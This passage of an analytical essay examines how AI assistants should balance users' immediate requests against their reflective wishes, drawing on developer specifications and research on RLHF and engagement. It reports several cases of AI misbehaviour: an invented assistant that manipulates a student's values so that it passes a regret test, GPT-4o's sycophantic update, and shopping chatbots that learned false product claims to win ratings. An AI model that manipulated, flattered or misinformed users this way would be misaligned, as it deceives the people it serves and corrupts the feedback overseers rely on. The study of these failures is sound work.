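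Whoever models a person's ideal self gains power over the real person, even without meaning to abuse it. Suppose a university commissions an assistant that predicts what each student would want if she were fully informed. If the designers include figures on how delegating affects exam results but nothing on sleep or stress, the assistant will predict that most students would want to work harder. Students could not easily object, because the university could dismiss their complaints as less informed. One reply is that the designers could show each student the prediction and the facts behind it and let her reject both, so that the prediction is only advice.

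### When the assistant changes the person who reflects

Marta's assistant talks to her every day and may influence what she knows, notices and cares about, so her judgment of it in June may partly reflect that influence. Brandt, Railton and Harsanyi were not writing about an adviser of this kind. Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* tries to deal with the problem by treating preferences as something the assistant's actions can change.

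Their condition for reflective endorsement depends on how a person would view a whole course of events, τ, given the preferences she has at the end of it, θ_T. Her dissatisfaction, D(τ; θ_T), is high if she would then prefer a readily available alternative to what happened. The assistant's behaviour is acceptable if D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε, where ε is the most dissatisfaction its designers will tolerate.

A manipulator could meet this condition. In an invented example, each assistant works with Marta for six months, and the designers tolerate regret of up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 10.

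| What the assistant does | Her wish to write for herself at the end (0–10) | Her regret (0–10) | Meets the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches her while she writes | 8 | 1 | Yes |
| Writes her assignments | 8 | 7 | No |
| Writes her assignments and persuades her that writing is pointless | 2 | 0 | Yes |

The manipulator meets this condition and leaves Marta with less regret than the coach does. The assistant that only wrote the assignments fails because it did not change Marta's values, so she could still see what she had lost. If this were the only condition, an assistant could meet it either by serving her better or by changing what she wants.

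Kanwal and Tran also limit how far an assistant may move a person's preferences from where they would have been under some baseline, such as a human tutor. Suppose Marta's wish to write would have stayed at 8 with the tutor, and the manipulator lowers it by one point a month. Over six months, the gaps are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which add up to 21. If the designers allow a total of 10, the manipulator exceeds it in the fifth month. A further limit is meant to control how fast preferences change, but its formula caps the size of the gap at any moment rather than how fast the gap grows, so a sudden change just under the cap would pass.

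Another constraint is that the person's factual errors should not be expected to grow. This would rule out telling Marta that the exam has no written part, but not persuading her that writing is dull, because that is a matter of taste. A constraint on "inner coherence", which limits conflict between a person's immediate wants and her deeper commitments, might even favour the manipulator, who could end the conflict between Marta's wish for a free evening and her commitment to learning by weakening the commitment.

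Much therefore depends on the baseline. If the designers compared the manipulator with an equally persuasive rival product, the gap would be zero. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the right baseline varies with the setting, and that comparing an assistant with no intervention is a poor test when someone is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. They describe a more cautious standard from Carroll and colleagues, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. The manipulator would fail this standard if Marta's original preferences counted. But doing nothing always passes, so an assistant that followed this standard would often do nothing.

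### Recording the reasons

Marta's change of heart might be easier to judge with a record of why she cared about writing. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) propose "thick models of value", which would represent a person's values along with the reasons for those values and how they support one another. A ranking of options leaves out this information. Someone who puts her career before her relationships has the same ranking whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. They think correcting preferences does not solve the problem, because nobody can work out from preferences alone what counts as full information or which conditions distort a choice.

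Written principles are often too vague to guide an assistant. Edelman and colleagues imagine an assistant told to be helpful, and a student who asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could give her the answers so that she passes, refuse so that she learns, or explain the concepts without giving the answers. All three could count as helpful, so the instruction doesn't determine which one the assistant should choose.

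One method, by Klingefjord and colleagues, treats values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". An AI system interviews people about what they pay attention to in a difficult decision, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants began by citing the Bible against abortion. On reflection, they cared about whether she could talk to mentors she trusted and connect the choice to her own faith. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair.

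An interview like this might show that Marta cares about finding her own way to explain a difficult idea. The assistant could then check her references and leave the argument to her, which might save half the evening without defeating the purpose of the course.

Thick models also offer a different way to judge a change in values. Kanwal and Tran measure how much a person regrets and how far she has moved, so a teacher who gives Marta a love of poetry might exceed the same limit as the manipulator. Edelman and colleagues would ask whether the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one, or explains when each of two conflicting values should come first. A change of any size could pass or fail this test.

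But a manipulator can supply reasons too. Like many of the 50 analysts in the trial, Marta might sincerely give her assistant's reasons as her own. Edelman and colleagues list the difference between moral help and subtle manipulation as an open research question, and accept that thick models are still mostly theoretical. Their definition could also exclude too much. If Marta needs to pass the course to keep her job, that goal is instrumental, but passing may matter more to her this term than how she explains an idea.

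Thick models do not remove the modeller's power, because someone still has to decide what counts as a value. But they could make that power easier to challenge if Marta can read and correct what the assistant records. A dated record would be especially useful. In June, she could compare her reasons with those she gave before the assistant had much chance to influence her, and ask what had changed her mind.

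## What should an assistant do when the two conflict?

Marta can wait until June to compare her reasons, but her assistant has to respond on Thursday night. Suppose she told it on Sunday that she wanted to write this assignment herself, and now she asks it to write the whole thing. Both were instructions, so the assistant can't choose between them just by doing what the user says. Most proposals for such cases set conditions on which instructions count, or on when the assistant should check with her, rather than favouring one side outright. Each either takes some of her time or limits her freedom to change her mind.

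### What developers have published

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, set out how Anthropic wants its assistant to behave. They ask Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life, and also to give weight to her long-term flourishing. They accept the kinds of dependence on Claude that a user "would endorse on reflection". A user who needs code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can just supply it. The situation is different if she has said she wants to improve her own abilities.

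Marta said something close to that on Sunday, so the test counts against writing her assignment, while her right to decide counts in favour. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to weigh such considerations, and they generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. They call the question of how much latitude to give users "frankly, a difficult one". They accept that relying on judgment makes an assistant less predictable, so Marta cannot be sure on Sunday what Claude will do on Thursday.

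OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's rules for its GPT models in October 2026. Two of the five values in the rules are faithfulness to human intent and human agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to Marta, which warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", since that would substitute the model's judgment for hers. GPT should still consider how she might respond with more information or more time to think, and it can raise these points "when appropriate". But it should not treat a prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made.

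Under this guidance, GPT could remind Marta of her plan and then write the assignment if she still wanted it. The words "when appropriate" leave open when and how often it should speak up. One reminder might help her, but by the tenth assignment she would probably find the reminders patronising. OpenAI's example of a user who might regret sending an angry email is an easy case, because few people would mind a short pause before sending one. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

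Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's similar admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Following the latest informed instruction

An assistant could settle the conflict by following the most recent instruction that the user properly understood when giving it. Similarly, in many legal systems a later will replaces an earlier one, provided the person understood what she was signing.

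The rule is easy to apply to Marta's inbox. She told the assistant to get her approval before sending anything, and she did not withdraw that instruction by approving fifty drafts.

The rule's main weakness, as the assignment shows, is that temptation usually comes after the plan. If the latest instruction always wins, what Marta asks for when she is tired on Thursday will always override what she planned on Sunday. Requiring the instruction to be informed offers some protection. The assistant could take ten seconds of her time to mention that students who got answers from a chatbot in practice did worse in the exam, and then do as she asks. But if the assistant also required her to be rested and calm, it could find a reason to disregard almost any instruction it thought unwise.

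People may also lack information about their own habits. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examines how people treat language models as authorities on personal questions, such as whether a relationship is right for them. The data included 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people. Participants were often unaware that they used AI in this way, and they expressed dissatisfaction after seeing the researchers' analysis. The sample is small, and few people would be pleased to learn that they treat AI as an authority on their personal lives. Still, the result suggests a simple way to help people give better-informed instructions. Once a month, an assistant could tell Marta that it had written nine messages to her partner and that she had changed one of them, then ask whether she wanted to continue.

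### Asking once about the policy

An assistant can also ask about a whole class of decisions instead of each one. For the inbox, it might ask, "Shall I send routine confirmations without checking with you?"

Marta spends ten minutes a day checking drafts, which adds up to 220 minutes over 22 working days. If she spends three minutes on the policy question and exempts 24 of the thirty daily drafts, checking the other six takes 44 minutes a month, so she saves 220 − 44 − 3 = 173 minutes. Suppose one in 500 of the exempted emails contains something she would have stopped. The assistant sends 528 of them a month, so about one will be bad. The policy is worth having if a bad email takes her less than 173 minutes to put right. The case for it is even stronger if she approves drafts by habit and would have missed the bad one anyway.

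This saves effort, but Marta has a harder question to answer, because judging a policy means imagining hundreds of future emails rather than reading one draft. In practice, the assistant will also decide which emails are "routine", so she gives up more discretion than she would expect from the question. If she skips the question, a default applies, and the developer is again choosing for her.

A good policy question would also distinguish advising, drafting and acting. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who like an AI's advice would also let it act for them. They used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisors answered each dilemma, and participants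 chose which they would rather ask.

| What the advisor recommended | Reasons it gave | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| The option that the participant's values favoured | The participant's own values | 31% |
| The option that the participant's values favoured | A competing value | 29% |
| The other option | The participant's own values | 40% |

People apparently liked an advisor that used their own values to argue for an option those values did not obviously favour. But the researchers inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire, so some participants may simply have agreed with the other option.

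Participants then considered new tasks, such as handling an apology or screening job candidates. The advisor that recommended the other option lost its lead, and when participants let an advisor act for them, they chose the three about equally often. Participants had read the advisors' answers to the dilemmas but could not see how they would handle the new tasks. Park and colleagues therefore do not attribute the change solely to people caring less about an advisor's reasoning as they give it more authority.

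The refusals are better evidence. For the same six tasks, participants turned down all three advisors in 12% of choices about whom to consult and 38% of choices about whom to let act. In a separate set of tasks, they refused a draft 27% of the time, even though they could have edited it. All these choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that an assistant should not treat a user's liking for its advice as permission to act.

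If an assistant asked about everything in advance, three roles in each of the nine areas of life that Wheeler and colleagues surveyed would require 27 questions, and many users would click through them unread. The assistant could instead ask about each policy when the first real case comes up, so that Marta has an email in front of her when she answers.

### Letting users bind themselves

On Sunday, Marta could tell the assistant to refuse her on Thursday. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

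The contract need not be absolute. In the first section's example, a task takes 4 units of effort and brings a later benefit of 6. Because the person halves the value of anything that is not immediate, the task is worth 1 in advance but −1 when it is time to start. Suppose Marta's assistant will write the assignment only after a wait and a reminder, which together annoy her by 2 units. On Thursday, writing it herself is worth −1 and backing out is worth −2, so she writes it.

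Now suppose she is ill, and writing would take 9 units of effort. Writing is worth −9 + 3 = −6, so she backs out. She would have agreed on Sunday, because even in advance the task would have been worth −4.5 + 3 = −1.5. A moderate obstacle can therefore stop her from giving in to ordinary tiredness and still let her out when she has a good reason. But she has to put up with the wait when she is ill, and somebody has to get the size of the obstacle right, because one worth −10 to her would make her write the assignment with a fever.

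Askell and colleagues want Claude to be more cautious about instructions that unlock unusual behaviour than about instructions to be more conservative. Their concern is safety, but a similar rule would suit self-control. The assistant could apply a new restriction at once and lift it only after a delay, as happened for some participants with the social media limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is imperfect because refusing is not always the cautious choice. If Marta has misjudged how long the work will take, a strict assistant could make her miss the deadline.

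Advance commitments also help only when the plan was wiser than the later choice. Emily, the chemistry student in Arpaly's example, would have used one to stay in a doctoral program she had good reason to leave. Short commitments limit this danger. Marta could bind herself for one assignment and see how it went before doing so for the whole course.

### Varying the rule with the decision

An assistant could decide case by case, asking more often when a mistake would do serious harm or be hard to undo, and otherwise just acting. In the simplest version, it asks when the chance that the user would object, multiplied by what she would lose from the mistake, is greater than the burden of being asked. Suppose a check takes her twenty seconds. If one meeting confirmation in a thousand is wrong and each mistake takes five minutes to correct, the expected loss is 0.3 seconds, so the assistant acts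 without asking. If one discount offer in twenty is wrong and each mistake takes ten hours of her time, the expected loss is half an hour, so it asks first.

Developers can also make some decisions easier to reverse. If the assistant held each email for ten minutes before sending it, Marta could stop a bad one without approving the rest. This would help only if she looked at the queue, and the delay would be a nuisance in a quick exchange.

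The calculation fails for the message to her partner. If the assistant's draft is as good as anything she would have written, the chance of an error is close to zero and, under the formula, the assistant should not ask. But she would still lose the chance to find the words herself. Some decisions therefore call for more of the user's involvement because they express her values, whatever the risk of a mistake.

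Park and colleagues' data give this idea some support. The third of participants who most clearly put some values above others refused an AI draft in 41% of cases, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest priorities. The analysis was exploratory, and the drafts were replies to friends who wanted advice. Stronger priorities had no clear association with refusing to let an advisor act, perhaps because many people in every group refused.

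The assistant cannot easily tell which decisions express a user's values, so it has to guess. Someone who has spent years building a relationship with a supplier may care about every line of a note that looks routine. The assistant would also ask its most personal questions at the worst moments, such as just after a quarrel.

### Norms for a role

All these rules start from what the user wants. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that this is the wrong place to start. They think preferences leave out too much to represent human values, because people construct preferences from their values in particular situations and may hold values that can't be compared on a single scale. A system that tried to satisfy Marta's preferences as fully as possible would have to assign one number to a free evening and another to learning to write, even if she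 has no rate for trading one against the other.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should follow norms that suit its social role and that the people it affects could agree on despite their different aims. We already judge human professionals by the norms of their roles. A good tutor doesn't write a pupil's essay, even if the pupil wants that, and a good secretary doesn't read the employer's private letters just because they might contain something useful.

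This approach gives weight to people whom the other rules leave out. Marta's teacher will mark the assignment as her work, and other students may have written their own. Her partner has an interest in whether the message comes from her. An assistant that considered only Marta's preferences, however carefully she had thought about them, could overlook these people's claims.

But a general-purpose assistant has no settled role. On Thursday night it could be a tutor or a ghostwriter, and the two have opposite norms. If Marta may choose the role, she will choose the ghostwriter when she is tired, which brings back the original conflict. If the developer or the university chooses, it gains the power over her that anti-paternalists fear. Agreement among everyone affected is also hard to organise, and existing norms may favour whoever had the most influence when they developed. The proposal is most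 convincing for products with a narrow purpose, such as a tutor that a school provides, where people already know roughly what a good one does.

### The inbox, the assignment and the message

The table applies each rule to Marta's three cases.

| Rule | Inbox | Assignment | Message to her partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest informed instruction | Keeps asking for approval | Mentions the exam, then writes it | Writes it |
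| One question about the policy | Sends the kinds of email she has exempted | Follows her policy on coursework, if she has one | Asks, unless she has set a policy on personal messages |
| Advance commitment | Keeps asking, and stops only some time after she tells it to | Makes her wait before it will write | Writes it, because she has made no commitment |
| Stakes, reversibility and values | Sends routine emails and asks about discounts | Reminds her of her plan, then lets her decide | Asks what she wants to say before drafting |
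| Norms for the role | Keeps asking, but may suggest exempting routine emails | As a tutor, comments on her work but does not write it | Helps her find her own words, as a friend might |

In the inbox case, only the rule based on stakes lets the assistant send emails without Marta's permission. She may well not object to any of them, but she reserved a veto, and the assistant would be taking it away because she seldom used it. That is a good reason to apply this rule only where the user has given no instruction. Asking her the policy question saves nearly as much and leaves the decision with her.

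The rules differ most over the assignment. If the course is a formality, a tutor's refusal wastes her evening, although her teacher might still object to the deception. If she enrolled to learn, an assistant that mentions the exam and then writes the essay has done what she asked but helped to keep her from learning. The assistant therefore needs to know why she is taking the course. Asking her at the start of term would take a minute, and her answer wouldn't be influenced by a deadline that night.

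The assistant can either write a finished draft of Marta's message or first ask her, "What do you most want them to understand?" The question takes her a minute to answer, and the message would then contain something she had worked out herself. If she replies that she just wants a draft, asking again would be intrusive.

### Sensible choices that add up badly

Each of these rules could work for Marta and still leave people in general with less control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They point out that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people. Firms needed workers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, so both had reasons to keep them reasonably content. If AI can do this work more cheaply, competition will push institutions to use it, and they will have less need to respond to human wishes.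 Losses of control in one area can then speed up losses in another, for example if companies that no longer need many workers use their wealth to influence the law. This can happen without any AI system seizing power or anyone making a foolish decision.

Individually sensible choices could produce a bad result for everyone. Suppose 1,000 residents want to write to their council about a new road, and each can save an hour by having an assistant write the letter. But every letter from an assistant makes the council take all the letters a little less seriously, a loss to each resident equivalent to 0.002 hours, or about seven seconds. A resident who delegates gains an hour and loses seven seconds, so delegating is worthwhile for her. If all 1,000 delegate, each gains one hour and loses two. No resident can fix this alone, because going back to writing her own letter would take her an hour and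 save each resident only about seven seconds.

Thinking carefully about her own letter would not change her answer. An assistant that asked her every question in this section would still conclude, correctly, that she was better off delegating it. She might also support a rule that everyone should write their own letters.

Critics reply that supporters of the argument underrate what people could do with loyal AI assistants, which can warn users that they are losing influence and help them organise against it. People would also keep their votes and property, and they have handed work to machines and institutions for centuries without losing control of their societies. Supporters answer that earlier machines still needed people to run them, and that loyal assistants could make competition worse, because Marta and her neighbours will each have an assistant helping them get ahead of the others.

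Neither side has much direct evidence, because the feared change would take years and have many causes. The argument is more persuasive for jobs and government than for personal email, since nobody's political influence depends on who confirms Marta's meetings. It also helps explain some of the survey answers. A person may, without contradicting herself, want the government to keep AI under human control and still hand her own letters to an assistant, because she wants a rule that binds everyone and sees little point in following it alone.

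## What do assistants learn from users' approval, and what could replace it?

After choosing a rule for these conflicts, a developer still has to build an assistant that follows it. Much of an assistant's behaviour comes from training on what people approve of, and people often approve of answers that agree with them or make decisions for them. Developers could instead rely on later feedback, written principles or users' own instructions, but the evidence for these is uneven.

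### From comparisons to behaviour

A company first trains a language model to predict text and then to imitate examples of good answers. Next it shows people pairs of answers to the same prompt and asks which they prefer. It uses these comparisons to train a preference model, which gives any answer a score, or reward, r. Finally, the assistant writes answers, the preference model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that companies now also train on material generated from written rules, but that human feedback remains central.

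The usual preference model assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

Suppose a user asks whether to accept a job. Answer A tells her to take it, while answer B sets out the main considerations and leaves the decision to her. If 60% of raters prefer A, the rewards that fit their choices are higher for A by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A system that always picks the answer with the higher reward will give A to everyone, including people who would rather decide for themselves.

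The gap of 0.41 measures how much raters agree, not how strongly they feel. It would be the same if the 60% only slightly preferred A and the other 40% strongly objected to it. It also doesn't show whether 60% of people always want the decision made for them or everyone wants it 60% of the time.

Real training is less absolute, because it penalises the assistant for moving too far from the model it started as. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version in which training multiplies the starting odds of A over B by e^(β × gap), where β is the strength of the training. With a gap of 0.41, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5^β. If the assistant began by giving each answer half the time, the results would be:

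| Strength of training (β) | Odds of A over B | Share of users who get A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 98% |

Stronger training therefore turns a modest majority into a near-unanimous one. The result also depends on how often the assistant gave each answer before training. If it had given answer A to one user in 1,000, training at a strength of 5 would raise that to fewer than eight in 1,000.

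### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI model to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. To test whether preference models reward it, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken guess to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available preference models. In roughly 30% to 40% of cases, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average.

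They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. The more answers they chose from, the more often the chosen answer agreed with the user in those cases, and the less often it agreed in the others. Training on preferences can therefore make an assistant more truthful as well as more sycophantic, depending on what the raters rewarded.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because she may share the misconception and reward an answer for confirming it. They have not tested this, but it is a reason to be wary of the thumbs-up button, which collects ratings from the person who asked.

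People also reward flattery about their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one rated its answers 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to take steps to repair the relationship. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reported three experiments with 2,405 participants in all.

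These findings are ratings and intentions, and the researchers did not check which participants later apologised. Newer models may also flatter less, since Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models. But if Marta had rated two answers about the quarrel with her partner, she might well have preferred the one that made her less likely to mend it.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

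OpenAI's checks before release also relied partly on users' approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces the company's first statement, in which it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. That may go too far because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down often identifies a bad answer. The mistake was to use the same kind of evidence both to train the model and to decide whether to release it.

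### Approval of disempowering conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for a broader problem in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads a user to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not her own, or act against her values. They measured risk rather than harm because a transcript rarely shows what a user values or does next.

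One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and a stronger one rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. Its ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Severe potential of each kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but if an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, the most common kind would appear in about 76,000 of them. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

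Marta's single message to her partner would fall well short of severe potential for distorted action, which means that a user hands over many decisions in different areas of life. But messages like hers were typical of the most common way Claude distorted actions, which was to write complete scripts for personal matters. Users seemed to send these scripts unchanged, and some returned to say they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

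To see whether users liked these conversations, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table compares the share of thumbs-up with the average for all rated conversations. It also gives Anthropic's figures for how often severe potential occurred in the main sample.

| What the conversation might distort | Severe potential | Approval when potential was moderate or severe | Approval when the user seemed to have adopted the belief or acted |
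|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

This seems to be evidence that people enjoy such help at the time and regret it once they see the results, though part of the pattern follows from the method. The researchers often identified distorted judgments and actions by the user's expressions of regret, and someone who has just written "it wasn't me" is unlikely to click thumbs-up. Most people who had adopted false beliefs still held them, and their ratings stayed high. Approval therefore seems least reliable when users cannot tell that something is wrong.

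The people who click these buttons are also not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues add that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Their definition allows for this, since it counts deference as disempowerment only if it leads to false beliefs, borrowed values or actions the person would not stand by. A user who has decided on reflection that she wants to be told what to do may be in the same position as someone who trusts her doctor. A thumbs-up does not show whether a user has made that choice or will soon regret deferring.

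A company does not have to train on these ratings directly, so the researchers also tested a standard preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude invent 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to produce disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers checked which ones the preference model selected. The share of disempowering replies among those selected changed little when the model had more replies to select from.

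This is better than one would expect from the users' ratings, but it also means the preference model gave little protection. The prompts were artificial, and the AI system that judged the replies was noisy. It sometimes treated two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best".

### Learning from engagement

A thumbs-up is at least an explicit judgment, whereas many online platforms learn mainly from engagement, meaning what people click on and how long they stay. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest finished it. The guest may have wanted more, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

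Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a thoughtful one. The thoughtful self gets a value v from each item, such as a video, until she has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − q after each item. Every item also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. With probability p, an item tempts the impulsive self to continue whether or not the thoughtful self wants to. If she visits at all, the expected length of her session, T, and her expected net benefit, S, are:

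T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first part covers the items she wants and the second covers those she watches only because she cannot stop. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1:

| Version of the platform | Items she wants | Items she watches | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
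| More tempting (q = 0.8, p = 5/6) | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| More tempting still (q = 0.8, p = 0.9) | 5 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

The more interesting and the more tempting versions both double the length of her session, but only the more interesting one benefits her. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell them apart, even if it wants to make her happy. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only how tempting its content is, the version with the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit. When more tempting items are also better, her benefit can rise with engagement up to a point and then fall.

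A developer that rewarded its assistant for long conversations would face a similar problem. Ten more messages could mean that Marta is working through a hard problem or that she keeps asking whether her partner is still angry. A short conversation is ambiguous too, since she may have got what she needed or given up.

In February 2023, Twitter's main timeline ranked tweets by predicting behaviour such as replying, sharing or lingering. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the top ten tweets from this timeline for each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. They then asked each user which tweets they would want to see more of.

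Users valued the tweets chosen for engagement very slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they valued the political ones less (by 0.18). The algorithm also selected tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Earlier experiments at Twitter showed that people spend more time on the platform when tweets are ranked this way. Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what people said they wanted in general, but a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted.

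*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that an assistant that offers help unprompted can observe when a user rejects an offer, but when it stays silent, it cannot observe whether she needed help. If developers reward it for offers that users accept, it will favour moments when accepting is easy. Marta's assistant could earn an excellent record by offering to confirm meetings, yet never ask about the client she is worried about.

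### Feedback after the consequences

One remedy is to ask for a rating only after the person has seen what the advice led to. Waiting for real consequences is slow and could expose people to harm, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates them. A user makes a decision after getting a chatbot's advice, a language model predicts the outcome, and an evaluator rates the advice in light of that outcome. The prediction does not depend on what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot cannot earn a better rating by raising false hopes.

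They trained shopping chatbots with and without this step, using a language model in place of human evaluators, and tested them on 200 people. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn a product's features only by asking. Participants rated the service before and after finding out whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
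|---|---|---|
| Average rating before knowing the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after knowing the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings hardly differed, so a company that looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings had learned to make false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution when it did not. The hindsight method also did better than training on an AI system's immediate judgments, so the gain did not come only from using a machine as the evaluator.

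Shopping suits this method unusually well because a television either has 8K resolution or does not. A simulator would find it much harder to predict how Marta's partner will take a message, or how a year of delegating assignments will affect her writing. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of events would need more elaborate simulation. The benefit was also small on a general test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better. The model scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings, and 0.667 after training on hindsight ratings.

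Hindsight also fails if people never discover the mistake or if the assistant has changed their standards. The Claude users who had adopted false beliefs continued to approve, and Marta had no regrets after the invented assistant persuaded her that writing was pointless. Developers therefore need to show evaluators facts about the outcome, as in the shopping study, and not just wait and ask whether they are satisfied.

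### Ratings after reflection

A developer can also ask people to judge an answer after the pressure that prompted the request has passed. A week after the quarrel, the assistant could ask Marta whether she was glad it had written the message, and the developer could train on her reply instead of her first reaction. Sharma and colleagues suggest periodic check-ins like this.

Some of the closest evidence comes from the Twitter study, in which Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the tweets people said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility than the timeline ranked by engagement. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement timeline. When asked what they want, people may choose content with biases they find more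 comfortable.

The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, so a larger pool might have contained more civil tweets from opponents. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets sharply reduced hostility without filling the timeline with tweets from the reader's own side. It worked because the researchers added their own standard to the users' wishes. Their question also took only seconds to answer, so it measured stated rather than reflective preferences.

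Getting enough thoughtful answers would be difficult. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) often gave assistants vague instructions such as "Improve the flow", and some said it was hard to explain why an answer was wrong. If only the most pleased or most annoyed users answer a question about last week, their answers will mislead a developer as much as their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did. Paying a random sample of users to answer would be better. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a preference model can also absorb biases from a rater's state. Waiting a week may not solve this, because a calm rater is in a particular state too, and may have forgotten how much the help mattered on the night.

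### Written principles

Developers can also write rules for how the assistant should behave and have an AI system judge answers by them. In the best-known version, Anthropic's Constitutional AI of 2022, a language model compares answers using a list of principles, and developers train the preference model on those comparisons. They could include a principle that the assistant should help a user compare her options before recommending one, even if most raters like being told what to do. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for such methods, because rules need not reflect raters' biases.

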